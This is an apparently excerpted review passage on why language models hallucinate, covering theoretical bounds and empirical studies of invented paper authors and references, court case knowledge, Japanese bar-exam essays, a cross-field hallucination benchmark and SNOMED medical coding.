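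Kalai and Vempala remark that their result would hold without the assumption that the training data is true. The minimum they prove is the same with or without false data, so it doesn't measure how much harm false data does. Kalai and colleagues discuss false training data only informally, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out". They expect it to raise error rates further, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

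The bounds apply to base models, not to the assistants that people use. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated in their sense, because it would not reproduce the distribution of its training text. Further training can move an assistant partway towards this behaviour, though exam-style scoring encourages it to guess.

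### A test with film records and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets with known monofact rates. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They copied some records more often than others and then drew 10,000 at random. They could vary the monofact rate from almost 0 to almost 100% by changing how uneven the copying was.

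The first models tested were n-gram models, which predict each item from the few before it. The main version used only the previous item, and after training it generated 10,000 records. Any record that did not match a true one counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, from about 0% when hardly any did to about 50% when all did.

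A model this simple can make errors that a chatbot would not. If two films share a genre, it may begin with the cast and director of one and finish with the year of the other. Miao and Kearns report that versions that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, but that their hallucination rates had the same relationship with the monofact rate.

A slope of one half can be consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, and in these models miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate. At a monofact rate of 60%, for example, a hallucination rate of 30% satisfies the bound if miscalibration is at least 30 points. The theory does not predict the one-half slope, though. Miao and Kearns chose not to treat the bound as an equation because the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model and the data.

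They then deliberately made calibration worse by giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training records, about 6%, without changing the original training set. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate. Giving extra weight to every record had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged.

Repeating records in the training data can reduce hallucination by worsening calibration. The model produces a repeated record more often than the record's share of real text would justify. Some of the extra probability comes from combinations absent from the training data, nearly all of which are false. Suppose a calibrated model would devote 80% of its output to facts in its training data and 20% to new statements. If repetition raises the 80% to 90%, miscalibration rises by 10 points and the share of new statements falls by half, to 10%. Miscalibration in the opposite direction, with too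 much probability on new statements, would make hallucination worse.

Miao and Kearns also trained four small language models on invented biographies. In the best-known result, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate of T5-Small by about 40%. Two versions of GPT-2 improved by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came at the start of training. Late repetition made them hallucinate more. Today's chatbots are built much more like GPT-2 than like T5, so the smaller improvement is probably a better guide to how much repetition would help them.

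Another reason for caution is that these hallucination rates come from models writing freely, which can avoid mistakes by sticking to familiar people. A model asked for a particular person's birthday can't do that. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for specific details, its accuracy levelled off after the repetition but kept slowly improving without it. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts when nobody asked for them.

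### When the model has seen every fact

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a setting without the cause discussed so far, facts missing from the training data. The model is trained on a complete list of facts, and every statement not on the list is false. Its only task is to assign a confidence that a given statement is on the list. With unlimited memory, it would never make a mistake.

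A model with limited memory makes errors, and Guo and Li prove what the best possible errors look like. When the score penalises confident mistakes as training normally does, the most efficient use of memory is to give the same high confidence to every true fact and to a fraction of the false statements, and zero confidence to all other false statements. This is more efficient than forgetting some facts or becoming unsure about everything.

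Computer scientists have long used a similar trick in a data structure called a Bloom filter. It saves space by checking whether an item is on a list without storing the full list, but it occasionally reports that an item is on the list when it is not.

The fraction q of false statements that the model accepts depends only on the memory available for each fact:

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts about one false statement in a thousand, and with 20 bits about one in a million. Even the lower rate can let through many false statements, because there are so many possible ones. Suppose a model has learned 10,000 identity numbers of 13 digits each. There are 10 trillion possible numbers, so with 20 bits per fact it would accept about 9.5 million false ones as well as the 10,000 true ones. To reduce the false ones to about one, it would need about 43 bits per fact,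 which is roughly enough to store each number in full.

Saying "I don't know" whenever its confidence is low could in principle stop an assistant from inventing unseen birthdays, but it would not stop the assistant from stating the accepted falsehoods. Those have the same confidence as the facts, so any cut-off strict enough to reject them would reject every fact as well.

Guo and Li checked the prediction on very small models trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. Most false strings got scores near zero, but some scored as high as the true ones. They also trained Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model, to recognise 10,000 identity numbers or real ISBNs (book identifiers). The information needed to produce its scores was 14% to 22% more than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Its earlier training on ordinary text made learning faster but did not noticeably improve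 the trade-off between information and errors.

Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that little of this capacity is available for arbitrary facts, because grammar and reasoning improve a model's predictions much more and take priority during training. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) expressed this competition as a formula and tested it on small models. The models had to memorise simple relations, such as who is whose father, and learn rules for combining them, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. When the number of facts was held constant, having more rules to learn made the models accept more false relations, though larger models did better.

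### Telling a missing fact from a badly stored one

A wrong birthday looks the same whether the model never saw the right one or saw it and stored it badly. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two causes by adding them up. Suppose there are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers, and the model has seen the answers to M of them. It has B bits in which to store these. Then

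error rate ≥ (M/N) · d(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The first part covers questions whose answers the model has seen. The term d(B/M) is the lowest achievable error rate with B/M bits per fact, and it falls to zero once there is enough room to store every answer exactly. The second part covers unseen questions, on which the model can only guess.

Wang and colleagues calculated values for a 160-bit memory and 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each. Storing one answer exactly takes 3.32 bits, so the memory can hold about 48 answers.

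| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on seen facts | Minimum error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model is trained on more facts, its overall error falls slightly, but its error on those facts rises from almost zero to nearly 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. These figures assume that the model spreads its memory evenly over everything it was trained on. A model that stored 48 facts exactly and guessed on all other questions would do no better, with an overall error of about 89.1%.

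Overall accuracy cannot show whether a model's errors come from facts missing from its training data or from its limited capacity to store facts. To separate these causes, researchers can compare questions whose answers the model has certainly seen with questions whose answers it has not. If missing facts are the only cause, the model should do well on every fact it has seen, and making it larger without adding text should not change its accuracy. If limited capacity is a cause, errors on seen facts should increase with the number of facts and decrease with the size of the model.

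Wang and colleagues ran this comparison by teaching existing models a digit for each of many invented names. They trained only a small set of added parameters and varied its size. Errors on learned names rose as the number of names grew, and more added parameters postponed the rise. Errors on names the models had never seen stayed near 90%. Rewording the question also exposed errors sooner than asking it directly. So both causes are real, at least for invented facts added after pretraining. Wang and colleagues say their experiments do not cover conflicting evidence or outdated knowledge.

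For real facts, the evidence that limited memory is the problem is mixed. Li found that larger models recall more obscure facts, and in *LUMOS* they were better at recognising things that the corpus mentioned only once. Both results fit limited memory, although larger models have often trained on more text as well. But Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts they tested and often failed to recall them, which neither missing facts nor limited memory explains very well.

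The titles and authors of published papers would make a good test of Kalai and Vempala's theory. They point out that most papers appear many times online, in indexes, on university pages and in their authors' CVs. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, so the theory does not imply that a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may still do so because of limited capacity.

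## Authors and references of scientific papers

Scientific papers suit this kind of test because each has a published author list and a public citation count, which roughly measures its fame. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Sijia Zhong and four colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers. They gave the models each paper's title and year but no search tool. None of the three models is current.

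Zhong and colleagues started with 10 million random records from a literature index that ends in 2019. They kept English-language journal and conference papers with 1 to 20 authors whose details matched a second database, which left 1.92 million. By September 2025 the median paper had seven citations, and 37% had two or fewer. They sorted the papers into 13 bands, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096, and sampled up to 100 papers per band from each of eight disciplines: medicine, biology, chemistry, computer science, psychology, physics, materials science and mathematics.

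### Whether citations reflect the training data

Zhong and colleagues compared citation counts with two proxies for the models' secret training data. One was the number of Google results for a paper's exact title and authors. Short titles produced implausibly high counts, such as 49.3 million results for "Is this tragic or comic", an uncited paper by H. White. After the researchers removed the highest fifth of the counts in each citation band, the average stayed near three results in every band up to 128 citations. It then rose to 10 for papers with 257–512 citations and 282 for the top band. About 96% of the papers have 128 citations or fewer, so the search results show no clear trend for most of the literature.

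The other substitute was the number of times a title and its first author appear together in two open corpora, which is similar to the relevant document count in the trivia studies. In the corpus of the open model OLMo 2, the average rose from 0.02 matches in the lowest band to 661 in the highest, but the median was zero in every band except the highest. Capitalising every word of the titles cut the highest band's average from 661 to 18, so a count of zero may only mean that the corpus formats the title differently. Many reference lists also shorten first names to initials, which a search for "Ashish Vaswani" would miss.

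Zhong and colleagues argue that citation counts are a better proxy because they are more stable. That is reasonable, but the instability of the other counts also makes them a weak check. Those counts support the idea that the most famous few percent of papers appear more often in training data. For the rest, the link between citations and frequency in training data is still an assumption, though a plausible one, since each citation normally puts the paper's title in another reference list.

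### Naming the authors

A program compared each answer with the true author list and counted the matching names (M), the hallucinated names (H) and the real authors that the model left out (U). The main measure is

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

Suppose Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz wrote a paper, and the model answers "Adams, Baker, Evans". Two names match, one is invented and two are missing, so the error is three of the five names, or 60%. Unlike the scoring in the trivia tests, this measure gives partial credit. It also counts omissions and inventions together, so a model that answered only "Adams" would have an error of 75% without inventing anyone. In every band, though, the share of given names that were false was within about two percentage points of the share of real authors left out.

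For papers with 0–2 citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most-cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaged over the models, about 90% of the names given for papers with 65–128 citations were still false, so most of the improvement came above that range. The number of search results also rises there, which fits the idea that models do better on papers their training data mentions more often.

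The sample overrepresents highly cited papers, which makes the models look better than they would on papers picked at random. Only 178 of the 1.92 million papers had more than 4,096 citations. If each citation band were weighted by its real size, about 95% of the names given for an average paper would be false.

Famous papers might be easier for some other reason, so Zhong and colleagues controlled for the number of authors, title length, year and discipline. Each doubling of citations still cut the odds of error by 34% to 36%. One doubling would lower a 95% error rate (odds of 19 to 1) to about 92% (12 to 1), and a 50% error rate to about 39%.

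After controlling for citations and the other factors, discipline explained only about 2% of the remaining variance. Yet GPT-4o's average error was 97.1% in materials science and 85.0% in physics, and differences in fame can't explain much of that gap because each discipline had nearly the same mix of citation bands. Both results can be true because papers within a discipline differ from each other far more than the disciplines' averages do. Knowing that a paper is about physics therefore barely helps predict whether GPT-4o can name its authors, but anyone asking about hundreds of papers would notice that, by this measure, it got 15% right in physics and 3% in materials science.

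When the models didn't recall the authors, they wrote a typical author list. For single-author papers, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false. The average was higher in medicine (3.1), where teams are usually large, than in mathematics (2.1). About 17% of the false names were Chinese, close to the 16% among the real authors. Models similarly give a plausible date for a birthday they haven't learned.

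As in the trivia tests, the models could not abstain, because the prompt allowed only a list of names. Zhong and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how many of the errors would become abstentions if the models could abstain.

### Recognising authors without recalling them

Zhong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the 9,108 papers with multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the true author list and three false lists of the same length, with names picked at random from the same discipline, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o chose correctly for 84% of the papers with 0–2 citations, although it had named almost none of their authors unaided. Zhong and colleagues conclude that it fails mainly because it has trouble retrieving knowledge, rather than because it lacks it.

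Random lists may be easy to reject, however. One might combine a Finnish, a Korean and a Brazilian surname, whereas real co-authors often work in the same country. The researchers therefore tried two harder versions. In one, each false list replaced a single author with someone else from the discipline. In the other, it kept the first author and replaced one of the others with a person who had really published with that first author. (If a paper had only one author, the false options were three of that author's collaborators.) The published scores count guessing as zero. Converted back to plain percentages, they are:

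| Citations | Authors named unaided | Random lists | One name swapped | Collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1% | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| 65–128 | 6% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Over 4,096 | 64% | 100% | 95% | 96% |

Using real collaborators instead of random lists lowered the score on the most obscure papers from 84% to 65%. That is still far above chance, but the random lists had made recognition look better than it was.

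The harder versions may contain their own cue to the right answer. If the three false lists each replace a different author, each has one name that appears in no other option. The true list has no such name, so a test-taker could identify it without having heard of the paper. Zhong and colleagues don't specify whether the replacements fall in different positions. If they do, this could explain why questions with one name swapped were hardly more difficult than those with the whole team replaced. The cue can't occur for papers with one author, or for two-author papers in the collaborator version.

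A standard way to detect such cues is to hide the question and show only the options, as *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) does. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes how models can then pick the "odd one out" or infer the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on a ten-option test about images when the model saw neither the image nor the question. Zhong and colleagues report no run with the titles hidden, so it is unclear how much of the 65% comes from the names alone.

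Even without cues, recognition requires less stored information than recall. Choosing between four options takes two bits, while picking one surname from the 715,837 in the full collection of papers could take up to 19 bits, or somewhat fewer because some surnames are common. A model that has stored only a weak association between a title and its authors could therefore pass the multiple-choice test but be unable to write the names. GPT-4o evidently has some information about many obscure papers, but not necessarily their author lists.

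Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard for storage, since the model had to produce the answer itself. Letting models think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. If most author lists were stored but couldn't be recalled directly, a model that thinks before it answers should do much better. DeepSeek-R1 thinks first, yet its average error on the 9,108 papers was 87%, against 91% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that recall is not the main problem for obscure papers.

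### A signal before the answer begins

A language model internally represents the text of a prompt as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Zhong and colleagues studied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the logarithm of a paper's citation count from this state, and tested it on papers not used in the fitting.

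The probe explained 61.5% of the variance for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral. Predictions from the title's text alone explained 13%, and predictions from the discipline, year, number of authors and title length explained 4%. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among the papers, the probe predicted nothing. The hidden state therefore contains information about how well known a particular paper is, beyond what the title's wording or the paper's discipline reveals.

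Papers that the probe rated as more cited also had lower errors. In Qwen, the average error fell from 99.4% for the lowest-rated tenth to 84.3% for the highest. To estimate how much of the link between citations and errors goes through this signal, the researchers compared papers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of citations. They split the expected difference in error into a part that goes along with the probe's prediction and a part that remains when that prediction is held constant. The first part made up 67% of the difference in Qwen (95% confidence interval 57–77%) and 52% in Mistral (43–61%).

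These shares come from correlations. The probe might be detecting something else that rises with citations, such as how much the model has learned about the authors, and that could be what reduces the errors.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers shifted each model's hidden states from those typical of correct answers towards those typical of hallucinations while it answered questions about 50 papers that it normally got right. The error rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Random changes of the same size also raised the error, to between 30% and 48% in Qwen and about 50% in Mistral. Shifting the states along the direction that predicts citations raised it to 58% in Qwen and 64% in Mistral, so this direction has some effect beyond general disruption, at least on these few papers.

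Pushing in the opposite direction did not help the models name authors they had missed. A signal that a paper is famous doesn't supply its authors' names. The signal might be more useful for deciding when to abstain, since it is present before the model writes anything.

### Invented references and their fields

A model asked to suggest references can choose famous papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, references to more-cited ones matched the true details more closely (the correlation with the logarithm of citations was 0.75). GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals.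 Its accuracy on years was unrelated to citations.

Models can also confuse famous papers with each other. One generated reference combined the author list from "Generative adversarial networks", a paper with more than 19,000 citations, with a title that sounded like a survey of the same subject. Niimi attributes this to interference between similar records. The model seems to have blended several true records, which is different from learning two contradictory birth years for one singer.

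The engineer M. Z. Naser collected 69,557 references generated by ten small and mid-sized models for *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. A program searched three databases for each reference, scored the best match out of 100, mostly on the title, and counted any score below 80 as a hallucination. By that standard, the models hallucinated 26.6% of references in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering.

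Naser attributes this order to coverage in the training data but did not measure that coverage. The reasoning is that AI researchers publish open preprints and blog posts, which probably make up a large share of training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

Two other results fit the explanation. All ten models invented references more often when asked for recent work (74.1% overall) than when asked for classic papers (55.0%), which have had more time to appear in other texts. Naser also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. These results also lack a direct measure of training data.

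The way the audit checked references could partly explain the order of the fields. About 58% of the "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79, and Naser thinks these are probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. In a web check of 75 references in that range, 71 were real. Counting the whole group as real would lower the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%. Naser recalculated the rates this way for each model but not for each field. One of the databases is also especially useful for finding computer science and biomedical papers, which could make real references in those fields easier to confirm than engineering ones.

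The field rates may also mix two tasks, suggesting papers from memory and picking five from a supplied list. The rates for classic and recent papers, 55.0% and 74.1%, are both well above the overall 42%, so the overall rate probably includes the easier list task, and the field rates may too. The prompts for the memory task added pressure to guess. They told models to list at least eight papers but to cite only ones they were confident existed, which is impossible for a model that has learned of only three suitable papers.

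Zhong and colleagues' results give the order some support. They found that errors were relatively low in computer science and highest in materials science, even with a similar mix of citation counts in each discipline. They suggest that paywalls keep many materials science papers out of training data, but they did not measure this either.

There can also be large differences within a broad field. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation between 40 research areas within computer science. Invention rates also varied by model, from 14% to 95% across 13 models. The number of false references in published papers also depends on how much researchers use the models, so counting them would not isolate the effect of coverage. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found more false references in subfields where authors appeared to use language models more, with a correlation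 of 0.44.

Comparing models can help expose invented references. In Naser's audit, only 16.5% of the titles named by a single model matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those named by three or more. These figures may overstate how well the method works if they include the task in which all the models chose from the same list of real papers. But they fit the earlier point that two models that lack the same fact may invent different answers.

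Even with web search, models cite little-known papers less accurately than well-known ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three models with web search by giving them the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asking for complete reference entries. Only 51% of the entries were fully correct, and accuracy on individual details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this gap as a sign that the models still rely heavily on memory.

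Memory can't explain the whole gap, though. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60% on AI papers published in 2025 to 35% on those from 2026, even though all of them appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the drop to search indexes that had not caught up with the newest papers. When they had the models revise their entries against official publication records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78%.

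## Court cases and medical codes

Lawyers cite court decisions much as scientists cite papers, and models invent both. The popular explanation of hallucination seems especially likely to hold in law, where sources are often scarce, conflicting or out of date. Few people write about most decisions once the case is over. Each federal court of appeals in the United States covers its own area, called a circuit, and two of these courts can read the same statute in opposite ways, so a statement about the law may be true in New York and false in Texas. Courts also overrule old decisions, which hundreds of earlier documents may still cite as valid.

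In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of how well models know American case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the 94 district courts (where trials take place), the 13 courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court. They put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in more than 800,000 queries, and the models had to answer without consulting any outside sources. All four models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

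Nine of the question types had answers that a program could look up, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of these questions and Llama 2 on 88%. Dahl and colleagues did not count abstentions as hallucinations, so these figures count only wrong answers.

The other five question types had no answer key. One asked for a case's central holding, the legal rule that later courts take from it. The researchers asked each of these questions twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so the share of contradictory pairs is a minimum for the hallucination rate. GPT-4's share was 60% on the holdings of Supreme Court cases and 83% on those of appeals court cases.

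This method misses any error that a model repeats. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 usually answered that the litigation had ended, although the Court sends many cases back to a lower court. GPT-4 contradicted itself only 8% of the time.

### Obscure cases or harder questions?

Over all the tasks, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. That fits the idea that they struggle with cases few people write about, but the individual questions give a less tidy picture. These are GPT-4's error rates when the prompt included three example answers:

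| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

The differences in the first row mostly reflect how hard the question is at each level. The prompt included the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. That is enough to identify the Supreme Court, but the model still has to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts. The question about affirming or reversing has two possible answers for both the Supreme Court and the appeals courts, so the comparison is fairer, and the gap is only five percentage points. GPT-4 did hardly better than chance at either level.

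The last row shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4 probably hadn't learned the citations of district court cases better than those of Supreme Court cases. It may have abstained more often on the obscure ones, although Dahl and colleagues report that abstentions were rare overall. Another of their results suggests that a prompt can greatly change how readily a model answers. When asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 0% without examples and 100% with them. Adding examples would hardly make every correct quotation wrong, so the model presumably declined to answer until the examples showed it what an answer looks like.

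Comparing only Supreme Court cases avoids some of these problems, because the questions and the court stay the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by PageRank, a measure that gives a case more weight when other well-cited cases cite it. Hallucination rates fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2, they fell much faster above about the 90th percentile. Models' accuracy in naming who wrote scientific papers followed a similar pattern.

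Obscure court opinions are probably repeated rarely in the training data rather than missing from it. American court opinions are in the public domain, and Dahl and colleagues note that developers are known to have trained models on them. An obscure opinion may therefore have appeared once or twice, with the judge's name at the top, while students, journalists and later courts restated a famous one thousands of times.

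The models made the most errors on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969. The newest cases in the sample date from 2015, years before the developers finished collecting text, so the opinions were available. Commentary on a case takes longer to build up, which may be why the models made more errors on the newest ones.

Among the courts of appeals, the models did well on the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's reputation is evidently a poor guide to how much a model has learned about its cases.

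When the models couldn't identify who had written an opinion, they tended to give one of a few names. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean. Both judges served in the nineteenth century. Models similarly produce typical author lists for unfamiliar papers, but here the names all come from a short list of real judges.

### Overruled decisions

Two of the tasks seem to test change and conflict. In one, the models had to give the year the Supreme Court overruled a decision. GPT-4 got 73% of these years wrong when given examples and 81% wrong without them, and the other models did worse.

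However, the wording of the question reveals that the decision is no longer valid, so it can't test whether outdated training data leads a model to treat an overruled decision as current law. It tests whether the model can recall a date, which makes it closer to the birthday questions.

Dahl and colleagues also asked the models when the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 accepted it only 3% of the time, but it rejected true premises just as readily. When the prompt included examples, Llama 2 failed to confirm that any of the 15,000 real cases existed.

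The other task was to classify pairs of Supreme Court cases by whether they agreed. GPT-4, when given examples, was wrong on 45% of the pairs, and guessing would be wrong on half. A legal reference service had already classified each pair, so the correct answer was not in dispute even if the cases conflicted. A test of conflicting training data would need questions that different documents answer differently. This study is therefore mainly evidence about scarce training data, although law combines scarcity, conflict and change.

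Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still hallucinate. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point to hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. They worry more about people without lawyers, who may base a question on a mistaken idea of the law and are unlikely to notice when a model's answer relies on the same mistake.

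### Precedents and statutes in Japan

Within one answer, a model can hallucinate some kinds of legal source much more often than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write essays on 21 questions from the exam. Each model answered every question under three types of prompt, which gave 189 essays. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent the essays mentioned.

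Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number didn't match a real source, or if it misquoted one.

Models may do better on laws than on precedents because precedents are scarcer in training data. Textbooks, websites and judgments constantly repeat the main articles of the Civil Code, while each precedent appears in far fewer places. But Choi and colleagues did not measure how often either appears in training data, and two features of the test also favour laws.

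One possible reason for the gap is that the prompts for a third of the essays included the text of the relevant statutes, but no precedents. This can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if every hallucinated law came from the other, closed-book essays, the hallucination rate for laws in those essays would be at most about 25%.

Laws are also easier to get right by luck. A code numbers its articles in order, so a model that picks a number at random will often name an article that exists, whereas an invented date and case number will rarely match a real judgment. A reference that gave only the number of an existing but irrelevant article may therefore have passed the check.

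The rates by subject ranged from 14.8% in administrative law to 41.4% in criminal procedure. These figures combine laws and precedents, so a subject could rank high simply because its essays cited more precedents.

The models also differed in how much they cited. With the plainest prompt, o3 made 681 mentions, 35% of them hallucinated, and GPT-4o made 103, 12% of them hallucinated. Although o3 had the higher hallucination rate, it also made almost five times as many correct mentions, and the law professors who marked the essays gave it an average of 30 points out of 100, against 16 for GPT-4o.

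Adding statutes to a prompt that already contained sample answers cut Claude 3 Opus's rate from 17.6% to 5.1% and o3's from 30.8% to 22.8%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed.

### Law, research, medicine and coding compared

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares hallucinations across four fields. The researchers wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. To limit the cost, the researchers tested each model on 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and all 200 in coding.

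The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A program selected up to five claims from each reply, fetched the sources and checked whether they existed and supported the claims. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. For coding, the program instead counted replies that contained at least one invented software package or function, or an invented option for a real function. The coding rates are therefore not comparable with the others.

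These are the percentages for two leading models of the time:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| The same with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| The same with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Without web search, every model tested had a much lower hallucination rate in law than in medicine or research. Someone who had read only the earlier study of court cases might have expected law to have the highest rate.

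The questions may explain this. Dahl and colleagues asked about randomly chosen cases, most of them obscure. Many of the legal questions in *HALLUHARD* resemble exam questions. One is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic, on the night before an alleged assault, talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. A model can answer from rules of evidence that every textbook on the subject covers. The medical questions come from particular guideline documents, so a good answer has to cite details that may appear in only one place. The hallucination rate in a field depends on whether a test uses its well-covered or thinly covered material.

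Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate in medicine from 86% to 29%, leaving its rates in the four fields almost the same. Much of its trouble with medical questions therefore came from the limits of what it could recall and cite from memory. But search did not lower GPT-5.2's rate in law, and at least 29% of Claude's claims or replies still failed in every field.

The models failed more often on the content they attributed to a source than on the reference itself. Without search, 39% of Claude's claims on research questions had a reference failure, and 84% had content that the source didn't support. Search reduced these rates to 7% and 30%. Fan and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because titles recur across the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The details would then be scarcer in training data than the title of the same paper, but they did not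 measure this. The checking program was also somewhat less reliable on content, agreeing with human checkers 88% of the time, compared with 97% on references.

### Invented things and little-known ones

Fan and colleagues then ran a smaller test of 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. In art and research, they used the same wording to ask about real but little-known works, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about works they had made up.

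The results did not clearly differ between fields, but they did depend on whether the work existed. The models often abstained when asked about a made-up work, but more often gave a false answer when asked about a little-known real one.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains nothing about a made-up title, so the model has little reason to think it could answer. They think the data contains enough about a little-known title to encourage a guess, but not enough to get it right. If so, the risk of a false answer may be highest when a model has seen a little about something, rather than nothing. The test didn't measure how often the real works appeared in training data, so it can't show where that risk peaks.

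Other differences in *HALLUHARD* can't come from training data. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46% without thinking and 26% with the most thinking. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply also turned up again later in the conversation.

### Medical codes

Medicine provides an apparent counterexample to the link between scarcity and hallucination. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Logan Born and six colleagues tested whether models could label phrases in hospital notes with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list that gives each medical concept a long identification number. Hospitals use such codes so that one doctor's "high blood pressure" and another's "hypertension" are recorded as the same concept.

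The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 doctors' hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the test, the researchers marked the phrases to be coded, while in the others the models had to find them. They counted a code as hallucinated if it wasn't in the American edition of the list.

Without retrieval, the models hallucinated 11% to 19% of the codes. Counting each distinct code once raised the range to 19% to 55%, because the models reused real codes many times but mostly invented a new false one each time.

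The researchers used their company's software to count how often each concept occurred in discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of its codes that were hallucinated was −0.039. Rarer concepts had slightly higher shares, but frequency accounted for only about 0.15% of the variation.

Scarcity could still matter for medical codes, because hospital notes, besides being private, don't contain the answers. A relevant document, as the trivia studies define it, would have to mention both a concept and its code. Doctors don't write SNOMED codes into their summaries, so a term could appear in every summary without helping a model learn its code.

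The phrases with the worst results support this explanation. Many were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV, the average size of a patient's red blood cells. These terms are among the most common in hospitals, but web pages that give the SNOMED code for MCV may be rare. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a separate list for laboratory tests. For MCV it gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code. Its training data may have paired MCV with that code more often than with the SNOMED code.

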